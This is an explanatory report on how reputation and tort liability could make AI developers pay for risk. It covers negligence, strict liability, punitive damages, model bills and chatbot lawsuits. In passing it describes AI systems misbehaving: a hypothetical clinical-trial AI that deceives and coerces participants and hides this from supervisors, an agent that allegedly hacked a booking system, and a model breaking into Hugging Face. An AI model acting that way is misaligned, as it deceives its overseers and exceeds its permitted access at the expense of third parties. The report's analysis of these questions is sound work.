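Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some said that personal conflicts also played a part. Five years later, Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders had foreseen this, they would have had a strong reason to keep the seven happy.

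But the departure also added a competitor, and in Gan's model of the race, adding a competitor raises the danger. So researchers who leave a careless company and start a careful one can make the whole industry more dangerous, unless the new company persuades the others to take more care.

Anthropic has also lost staff over safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. His resignation made headlines around the world. On the day of the stock market debut, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters at a protest where more than 100 people called for a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. One resignation can make a problem public but does little direct damage to a company with more than 5,000 employees.

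Anthropic has had no visible trouble hiring. In 2025, before the controversy, the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. A reputation for safety may explain part of that difference, but Anthropic was also smaller, growing quickly and offering shares that might rise a lot in value. Some researchers who care about safety join the company they consider most careful, while others refuse to work for any of the competing developers.

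Owning shares can make staff less willing to punish unsafe conduct. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232bn in shares, or about $44m each on average, although the holdings are surely very unequal. Employees who weren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee with $10m in shares loses $500,000 if a delayed release lowers the price by 5%. They would lose far more in a disaster that destroyed the company, but may think a disaster unlikely or expect to sell before one happens.

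Money can also make staff more independent, since an employee who has sold $1m of shares can afford to resign. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of their wealth is still in the company. Founders and senior employees, who have the most influence over safety decisions, usually have the most to lose from a lower share price.

### Cheated customers and injured strangers

AI companies have not been public for long enough to provide much evidence from share prices. Older industries have. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have spent decades measuring how much companies lose when their misconduct becomes known. Their method works roughly as follows:

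1. Measure how far the company's market value falls when the news breaks, leaving out any change in the market as a whole.
2. Subtract fines, damages and other legal costs.
3. If the company lied about its profits, also subtract the amount by which the lie had inflated its value.
4. Treat the remainder as the loss of reputation.

Suppose a company's value falls by $500m after a scandal in a calm market, and its legal costs come to $450m. Only the remaining $50m is the estimated loss of reputation, which is the profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers buy less, lenders charge more or suppliers demand stricter terms.

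Companies that deceive their investors lose much more. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for false financial reports. For every dollar by which the false reports had inflated a company's value, the company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation, about seven and a half times the expected penalties.

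Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that environmental violations, by contrast, cost companies little beyond the legal penalties. Companies that faced larger penalties lost more market value.

The likely explanation is that people punish a company when they fear being its next victim. An investor who learns that a company lied about its profits will doubt its other claims and want a higher return before lending it money. When a factory pollutes a river, its customers have no such worry, because its goods are as good as before.

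British evidence fits this explanation. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied companies that had broken financial rules. The fall in market value was on average almost nine times the fine, but companies whose misconduct hurt third parties, rather than their own customers or investors, did not suffer this loss of reputation.

If AI companies follow the same pattern, a coding agent that damages its customers' systems will cost the developer a lot of business, but a model that escapes and attacks strangers may cost it little beyond what the courts award. In the base case, R would fall from $400m to nearly zero for a precaution that protects only third parties. Better auditing would then barely strengthen the reputational incentive, because exposure would cost the developer almost no business. The developer would still gain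 $200m by skipping the precaution and face only $50m in expected liability.

The boycott of ChatGPT is a partial exception. Most of the users who left had little reason to fear autonomous weapons, so they were at least partly acting for other people. Their reaction was brief, but it shows that R need not be zero when strangers are at risk. Customers may also treat an attack on strangers as a warning about their own safety. A business that lets an AI agent into its computer systems would want to know why the same developer's model broke into someone else's. When a factory pollutes a river, its customers learn much less about the goods they buy.

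When a company makes promises about safety, it also puts its customers' trust at stake, even if the risk falls on strangers. If it tells customers and investors that it completes certain tests before every release and then skips them, it has deceived people who do business with it, and Karpoff's results suggest that reputational losses are large in such cases. But a company can avoid the loss by openly withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, or by making only vague promises. Fear of being caught in a lie may therefore lead companies to promise less, unless customers or investors insist on specific commitments or the law requires them.

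## How would liability make developers pay for risk?

Customers and investors may barely react when a developer harms only strangers, so most of the penalty has to come from the courts. In the base case, the expected liability is only $50m, partly because victims have an even chance of making the developer pay and the developer can pay at most $10bn. Some legal scholars would raise the penalty by replacing negligence with strict liability, while others would keep negligence and make it easier to prove.

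### What a company pays under each rule

A court that applies negligence has to decide how much care was reasonable. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. By this test, a company was negligent to leave out a precaution if

**B < P × L**

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would have reduced the chance of an accident, and L is the loss from the accident.

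*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates this with a developer that chooses among three sets of safety measures for a model that could cause a $200bn catastrophe. We assume for now that the developer could pay for all the harm.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $4,000m |
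| **Basic** | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $2,010m |
| **Advanced** | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $1,050m |
| **Comprehensive** | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $400m |

*Costs and risks from Ramakrishnan's example. The last two columns follow from them.*

The comprehensive measures cost $150m more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800m of expected harm. A court that knew these figures would find a developer negligent for doing less. A developer that took only the advanced measures would save $150m but expect to pay $1bn in damages, so it would do better to spend the full $200m and owe nothing.

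Under strict liability, if your pet tiger bites a neighbour, you have to pay however good your fence was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for treating the most advanced AI in much the same way. The developer then bears the whole total in the last column, which is lowest with the comprehensive measures, so the developer takes the same care as under negligence. But the developer also has to pay for the $200m of expected harm that remains, which under negligence would fall on the victims.

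The choice between negligence and strict liability can decide whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the model would earn $300m before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $100m and releases it. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $100m and keeps the model off the market. If nobody else would have benefited from the model, that is the right decision, because the $400m cost exceeds the $300m benefit.

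Economists distinguish how carefully a company acts from its activity level, which is how much of a dangerous activity it undertakes. The usual example is a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. Even a careful driver endangers more pedestrians by driving the extra miles, but few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would expect to pay for any harm caused on those extra miles too. An AI developer's activity level includes how many models it trains, how soon it releases them and how widely it uses them internally, the choices that a race distorts most.

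Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that negligence law doesn't cover these choices, because not building a system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution under current American law. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He sees no reason why a court couldn't rule the same way on an AI model. He also found that AI developers defended themselves by arguing that they had been careful, and found no case in which one argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

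Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that its developer knew was very dangerous. But a jury may be less likely to fault a release when several competitors have released similar models.

### What courts don't know

The Hand formula is easy to apply here because the table gives every number. In a real trial, nobody could say with confidence that a set of tests would have cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. The victims would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken and persuade a jury that it was worth the cost.

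Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a departure from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This works badly in a race if every company has cut its testing, because a careless developer can then point out that it did what everyone else did.

Judges can reject that defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. But the uses of a radio were well known in 1932, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. Much safety work consists of looking for methods that don't exist yet.

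Suppose the developer in the table already takes the comprehensive measures. It could spend $60m on research that has a 50% chance of finding a way to cut the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. Success would prevent $160m of expected harm, so the research is worth $80m on average. Under strict liability, the developer would save that $80m in expected damages, so it would fund the research. Under negligence, it already meets the standard and owes nothing, so the research would only cost it money. Success could also raise its future costs, because courts might then expect it to use the new method.

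Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, regards this as a major advantage of strict liability. He adds that strict liability is simpler to apply, since courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that few judges or jurors understand.

### Proving what caused the harm

Even under strict liability, victims have to trace the harm to a developer. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Victims who do identify the model may find that several other companies have modified it or built it into their products.

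A victim suing for negligence must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If a chatbot's bad advice injures someone who can show that the developer skipped a month of tests, the victim must still show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil argues that this may be difficult, because even experts can't tell why a model gave a particular answer.

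Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this requirement when it would have left a whole class of deserving victims without compensation. They did so in the asbestos cases, where a worker with cancer often couldn't show which manufacturer's fibres had caused it. In 1998 a federal appeals court also ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Judges tend to relax the requirement more readily when the defendant has clearly behaved badly. Ramakrishnan suggests, more speculatively, that they might demand stronger proof of cause from victims who no longer had to prove fault.

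### Strict liability in the base case

If strict liability worked perfectly, it would raise h, the chance that the developer has to pay after an accident, from 0.5 to 1. The expected liability for skipping the tests would double from $50m to $100m. With $80m of expected damage to its reputation, the developer would expect to lose $180m. That is less than the $200m it would gain, so it would still skip the tests.

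Problems of proof make the shortfall larger. Suppose victims can trace the accident to the developer 80% of the time, and can prove negligence in 62.5% of those cases. Multiplying these gives the base case's h of 0.5. Under strict liability, victims must still trace the accident but need not prove negligence, so h rises to 0.8 and the total penalty to $160m.

| | Developer can pay $10bn | Developer can pay all $30bn |
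|---|---|---|
| **Negligence, h = 0.5** | $130m | $230m |
| **Strict liability, h = 0.8** | $160m | $320m |
| **Strict liability, h = 1** | $180m | $380m |

*Expected loss of reputation plus expected liability. Cutting the corner gains the developer $200m.*

Ability to pay matters more here than the choice of rule. Ordinary negligence deters a developer that could pay for all the harm, but even perfect strict liability fails to deter one that has only $10bn. Under strict liability with h at 1, the developer would need $12bn for skipping the tests to become unprofitable. If the accident threatened only strangers and did not damage the developer's reputation, it would need $20bn. Negligence with h at 0.5 could not deter it in that case, because the damages would have to reach $40bn and the accident does only $30bn of harm.

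### Charging for catastrophes that didn't happen

Nobody can collect damages from a company that a catastrophe has bankrupted, or in a country where the courts have stopped working. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident that shows something much worse could have happened. The court would add punitive damages, which are damages above the victims' loss, to cover the disaster the developer had risked.

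In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, an expected harm of $2bn. Each participant therefore receives $100,000 for their own harm and $20m in punitive damages, a hundredth of the $2bn.

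Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's share:

**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this victim | $20m |
| N | Expected harm from disasters too large to compensate | $2bn |
| CP | This victim's own loss | $100,000 |
| CT | All the harm that the developer can compensate | $10m |
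| EP | How closely the risk of disaster follows this victim's type of injury | 1 |
| EA | The average of that figure over all the injuries | 1 |

*The clinical trial figures are Weil's, except the last two, which his result implies are equal.*

EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halve the risk of the victim's injury also halve the risk of disaster, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. Punitive damages would rise with the elasticity, so someone the system deliberately deceived would receive more than someone harmed by an ordinary software bug. Without this adjustment, a developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing minor accidents without reducing the risk of disaster.

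N is the hardest figure to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a disaster, then estimate for each the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would then do it. A 10% chance of being capable and a 2% chance of then doing it would give the 0.2% in the example. The total would be a minimum, because evaluators will miss some dangers. They must also judge the risk as a reasonable person could have judged it before release.

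Under Weil's arithmetic, the developer pays in full only if the smaller accident is sure to happen. If that accident had a 10% chance of happening, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay only $200m for creating $2bn of expected harm. The formula can correct this if CT is defined as the harm expected before release, which would be $1m instead of $10m. Each participant would then receive $200m, and the total would rise to $20bn, twice what the developer in the base case could pay. The scheme therefore works best for dangers that often cause minor accidents first. He accepts that it works poorly if developers expect few such warnings.

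There are legal obstacles too. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards that are many times the victim's loss, as here, where the multiple is 200. They also have no precedent for making a defendant pay for harm that never occurred. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he considers legislation more likely.

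Weil also concedes that liability can't cover one of the main harms of a race. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a system that hurt people, no court would make Meta pay. Even a perfect liability rule would let each developer put pressure on its rivals without paying for the resulting harm.

### Can negligence do the same job?

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and wrote the article on tort law with van der Merwe and Anderljung, wants to fix negligence law, chiefly by letting a model's behaviour count as evidence against its developer. Suppose a model breaks into a stranger's bank account, which would be a crime if a person did it. Under his malfunction doctrine, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that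 it had taken reasonable care.

Courts already draw a similar inference when a product fails in a way that careful manufacturers normally prevent. Many people who understand AI systems have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access, so the doctrine would help victims who can't find an expert to testify for them. It wouldn't cover every mistake. If a medical chatbot suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the error wouldn't count as a malfunction under the doctrine, and the patient would still have to prove negligence.

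Ramakrishnan would also have courts extend developers' duty of care, so that they must take care not to release systems that commit fraud. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, so it usually provides no compensation when a careless developer's AI sales agent cheats a customer out of money.

One of his arguments against strict liability is that some companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose the developer in the safety table has only $5bn. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $50m with the basic measures (1% of $5bn) and $25m with the advanced ones. Including the cost of the measures, its totals are $60m and $75m, so it chooses the basic measures and leaves the public with $2bn of expected harm. Under negligence, it could avoid liability by being careful. If courts required the advanced measures, it would spend $50m on them rather than face $60m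 in safety costs and expected damages.

But the example also shows that negligence liability would improve the developer's behaviour only if courts asked for less than society needs. If they demanded the comprehensive measures, as the Hand formula implies they should, the developer would have to spend $200m to avoid a cost of $60m, so it would stay with the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

Negligence may also have the advantage of generating more publicity. Victims who have to prove fault search the company's records for evidence of what its managers knew. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI rushed out the chatbot he used over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Evidence of such conduct can damage a company's reputation, and victims would have less reason to look for it under strict liability. In the base case, a fall in q, the chance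 that misconduct becomes known, from 0.2 to 0.075 would cancel the $50m that strict liability adds. But a trial happens only after an accident, so lawsuits can hardly change q for a catastrophe with an added chance of 1%. This advantage therefore matters mainly for frequent harms.

Ramakrishnan admits that both rules can discourage developers from looking for danger, since a worrying test result may later help a victim in court. Because of this and the bankruptcy problem, he concludes that the United States urgently needs requirements that apply before release, enforced by government or neutral experts. He and Weil therefore disagree partly about how much liability can achieve under any rule.

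### A model bill for catastrophes

Support for strict liability grew during 2026. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American law already had a suitable rule, the one it applies to very dangerous activities. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

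The most detailed proposal is a bill that any state could adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable when an AI model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1bn of property damage within 12 months.

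Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models that could cause harm on this scale and whose developers have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to make its customers pay. Universities, users and companies that only build products on the model would be exempt, although victims could still sue them under existing law.

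When several large developers contribute to a model, the bill would make them jointly liable, so victims could demand the whole sum from any of them. Suppose developer A is 20% responsible for $30bn of harm and can pay $25bn, while developer B is 80% responsible and can pay $10bn. If each owed only its own share, A would pay $6bn and B would pay everything it had, leaving victims $14bn short. Under joint liability, B would pay $10bn and A the remaining $20bn. A would then have a strong reason to check how careful B was before sharing a model with it.

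However, joint liability only partly solves the problem of bankruptcy. Weil estimates that it would increase the maximum damages companies could pay by less than a factor of ten, and many serious AI disasters could cost more than this higher maximum.

The bill's high thresholds protect small developers and everyday uses, but they also limit strict liability to cases where developers are least likely to be able to pay. The clinical trial in Weil's example would fall far below those thresholds. His punitive damages would start with that type of accident, so a legislature could sensibly combine them with the bill's strict liability.

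A separate rule covers open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can run and alter them. For five years after release, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or any model derived from it. This liability would apply even though the developer could not withdraw the copies or control what people did with them. Limiting it to foreseeable catastrophes would also bring back some of the dispute over what the developer should have known, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

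### Innovation, open models and other people's misuse

Critics fear that strict liability would stop developers from releasing useful technology. The model in the earlier example earns its developer $300m and has $400m of safety costs and expected harm. If it also helped researchers find treatments worth $500m to patients, society would gain a net $400m from its release. The developer would still keep it off the market, because the developer would pay for all the harm but not collect all the benefit.

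Weil proposes paying developers for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. But Ramakrishnan points out that a grant to the company doesn't change how it handles a particular request. Suppose a programmer asks a model for security code that is worth $500 to them and earns the developer $5. One in every 10,000 people who ask for it uses it in an attack that costs a stranger $1m, so each answer creates $100 of expected harm. Society gains from answering, but a strictly liable developer would refuse, with or without a grant. Under negligence it could answer, because the benefit makes the risk reasonable. A strictly liable developer could also answer if it charged more than $100 for the code, but this is hard when customers pay a flat monthly fee.

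Misuse also raises a question of fairness. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's cryptocurrency accounts. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the thefts, and he thinks almost no court would accept that. Limiting the rule to unusually dangerous abilities helps, but courts would then have to decide which abilities qualify. A model that finds weaknesses in complex software, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers. As more companies offer such models, it will also become harder to call them unusual, and American courts normally require an activity to be unusual before they treat it as abnormally dangerous.

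The model bill avoids the problem in the programming tutor example, since the amount one thief steals is far below $1bn, but it doesn't solve the problem of open models, where the developer has the least control over misuse. Open models let independent researchers study safety and help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. A developer that bears the full cost of misuse but earns nothing from these benefits may keep its models closed.

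Liability can also push developers towards open release, because a company that runs a model on its own computers keeps records that could connect it to an attack, while a stranger running a published copy may leave none. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, similarly warned the US Senate that if the law punished developers for letting thieves steal a model but not for publishing it, developers could avoid liability by publishing. The five-year rule removes this legal advantage, but victims would still have to prove which model the attacker had used.

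*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) adds that strict liability could lead AI companies to move into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for what other businesses do with its model may prefer to offer the service itself and keep control. This would allow careful supervision but reduce competition.

### Has liability made other industries safer?

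Workplace injuries provide some of the best evidence that liability improves safety. American employers generally have to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, which is close to strict liability, and larger employers pay higher insurance premiums if they have more accidents. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) estimated that without this system the workplace death rate would be more than a fifth higher. Employers know a good deal about these accidents because they happen often, so the result is a better guide to everyday AI errors than to rare disasters.

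In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the same two economists, Viscusi and Moore, tested whether liability discourages innovation by comparing manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, presumably because companies looked for safer designs. At very high costs, it reduced research. Critics are therefore probably wrong to expect any increase in liability to slow innovation, although a very large one might.

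High liability can discourage companies from making useful products. Lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the American market, and companies developed new ones after Congress shielded manufacturers from much of their liability. Vaccines also protect people who never take them, so manufacturers were paying for the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. Developers of AI models that help defend computer networks or find new medicines may be in a similar position.

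Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They found little statistical evidence that it had reduced accidents involving products such as cars and small aircraft. For each dollar that victims receive, roughly another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs. They argue that companies already have other reasons to make such products safe, since customers avoid dangerous goods and regulators set standards.

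Both reasons are much weaker when an AI system harms strangers, because the developer's customers may not mind and American regulators don't inspect advanced models the way they inspect aircraft. The case against product liability for cars is therefore a poor argument against making AI developers pay for harm to third parties, even if lawyers would take a large share of the money.

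## What must AI developers pay for under current law?

No U.S. federal law sets out when an AI developer must pay for the harm its models cause. Victims rely mostly on state rules about negligence and product liability, which courts developed long before AI. State attorneys general can also sue companies that deceive consumers. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but the fines are small. Members of Congress have proposed several liability bills, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

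| Rule | In force? | Who can enforce it | What a developer may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence and product liability (US states)** | Yes | Injured people | Their losses, and sometimes punitive damages |
| **Deception laws (US states)** | Yes | Mainly attorneys general | In Florida, up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
| **SB 53 (California)** | Since January 2026 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1m per violation |
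| **RAISE Act (New York)** | From January 2027 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |
| **Product liability directive (EU)** | From 9 December 2026 | Injured individuals | Their losses, with no upper limit |

*The main rules as of 5 December 2026.*

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts apply strict liability to defective products but not usually to services. A dentist pays for a patient's injury only if the dentist was careless, whereas the manufacturer of a defective drill may have to pay even if it was careful. Much of the litigation over chatbots is therefore about whether a chatbot is a product.

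The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product because the claim concerned flaws in its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Courts treat books similarly. A publisher would be strictly liable for printing a cookbook in poisonous ink, but not for bad advice in the text.

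In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other judges are free to disagree with the ruling.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging negligence and defective design. OpenAI replied that their son had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. Many other families have since sued, and by December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that features which encourage emotional attachment are design defects.

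If California courts treat ChatGPT as a product, victims can win without proving that OpenAI was careless. They must show that ChatGPT's design caused the injury, and OpenAI can then avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Most of these suits concern people who used the chatbot themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. An early exception is the suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was 83 when her son killed her in 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Product liability generally protects bystanders as well as buyers, so the case could show how far developers must pay for harm to third parties.

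As of December 2025, no court had held a company liable in the chatbot cases (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025). A year later, the dispute in San Francisco over products and services was still unresolved.

### Can a developer blame the AI?

AI agents sometimes do things that neither the user nor the developer asked for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place. The developer in such a case might argue that the agent, acting alone, caused the loss.

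California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the victim was partly to blame, and a victim who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness. AB 316 therefore stops h, the chance that the developer has to pay, from falling as agents become more independent, but does little to raise h.

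Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Victims would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and the industry has few settled standards of care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that victims don't always need to know what happened inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that breaks into a booking system.

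### State fines and federal pre-emption

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act is similar. Neither law lets victims sue for damages, and the fines are tiny compared with the gains from racing. Suppose the developer in the base case breaks its published plan by skipping the tests. A $1m fine with a 20% chance of discovery adds $200,000 to its expected penalties, which were already $70m too low to deter it.

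A daily fine could do more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law that would allow fines of up to $1m per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A violation that lasted a month would raise the developer's expected penalties by only $6m, but one that lasted a year would raise them by $73m, just enough to close the gap.

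The same draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law. President Trump has urged Congress to override state AI rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and AB 316 remained in force a year later.

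Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so broad (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive a law of this kind because they don't depend on rules written for AI. A state law based on the Future of Life Institute's model bill would be more vulnerable to pre-emption, since that bill imposes strict liability only on developers of large models.

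### When a company breaks a safety promise

Deception laws punish companies that mislead their customers. They also protect reputation as an incentive for safety, because customers can't reward safe developers if every developer can falsely claim to be safe.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. According to the complaint, OpenAI falsely told the public that:

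- it was dedicated to safety, as a core part of its mission;
- ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing;
- ChatGPT could handle complex tasks reliably.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of known dangers and collected children's data without their parents' consent. It includes a separate negligence claim. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

A penalty for deception deters much more strongly than damages of the same size, because the state doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. In the base case, the developer expects to pay damages only if skipping the tests causes an accident and the victims then win, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. A penalty for lying about the tests could follow as soon as the conduct became known, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the state always won, each dollar of that penalty would deter as much as $40 of damages,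 and a penalty of $350m would close the $70m gap. Damages would have to rise by $14bn to do the same.

Whether Florida could collect that much depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If the court counts each misleading statement as one violation, a hundred statements would cost OpenAI at most $1m. If it counts each misled customer instead, 35,000 customers would be enough to reach $350m, and ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, according to the complaint.

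Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits, too, mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. For example, the states say OpenAI never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits may therefore cover some conduct that endangers people who aren't OpenAI's customers, even though consumer protection laws exist mainly to protect customers.

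A broken promise is easier to prove when the promise was specific. A court can check whether a developer spent a fifth of its computing power on safety, but not whether safety is "core" to its mission. Deception laws alone therefore give developers another reason to keep their promises vague. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and fining them for violating it or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer can still publish a weak plan, and the fine is small.

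Investors can also sue. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it could owe shareholders damages if it misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. Those damages would go to investors, not to people injured by an unsafe model.

### What has Congress proposed?

The most detailed liability proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. A victim could win by proving any one of the following:

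- the developer was careless in designing the system;
- the developer was careless in its instructions or warnings;
- the system didn't live up to an express promise by the developer;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

The last route is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer had no contract with the victim. A jury could infer a defect from the type of accident if nothing else fully explained it, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

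Victims who blamed a bad design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A developer would therefore escape this claim if nobody had yet invented a safer method, which raises Weil's concern about research again. The bill's drafting is also odd on attacks against companies. One heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the bill lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue.

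| Proposal | Stage | Who could go to court | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** | Bill introduced in 2025 | Individuals, groups and attorneys general | Injury, damage to property, financial loss and serious distress |
| **CLAIM Act** | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 | People harmed by AI agents, including third parties | Harm that the agents cause |
| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Announced 30 September 2026 | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Hacking by AI agents |
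| **Anthropic's draft** | Leaked 16 October 2026 | The Commerce Department | An imminent risk of catastrophe |

*Liability and enforcement proposals in Congress.*

Trahan's proposal, which Wu reported, is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It focuses on AI agents, while the AI LEAD Act covers almost any AI system.

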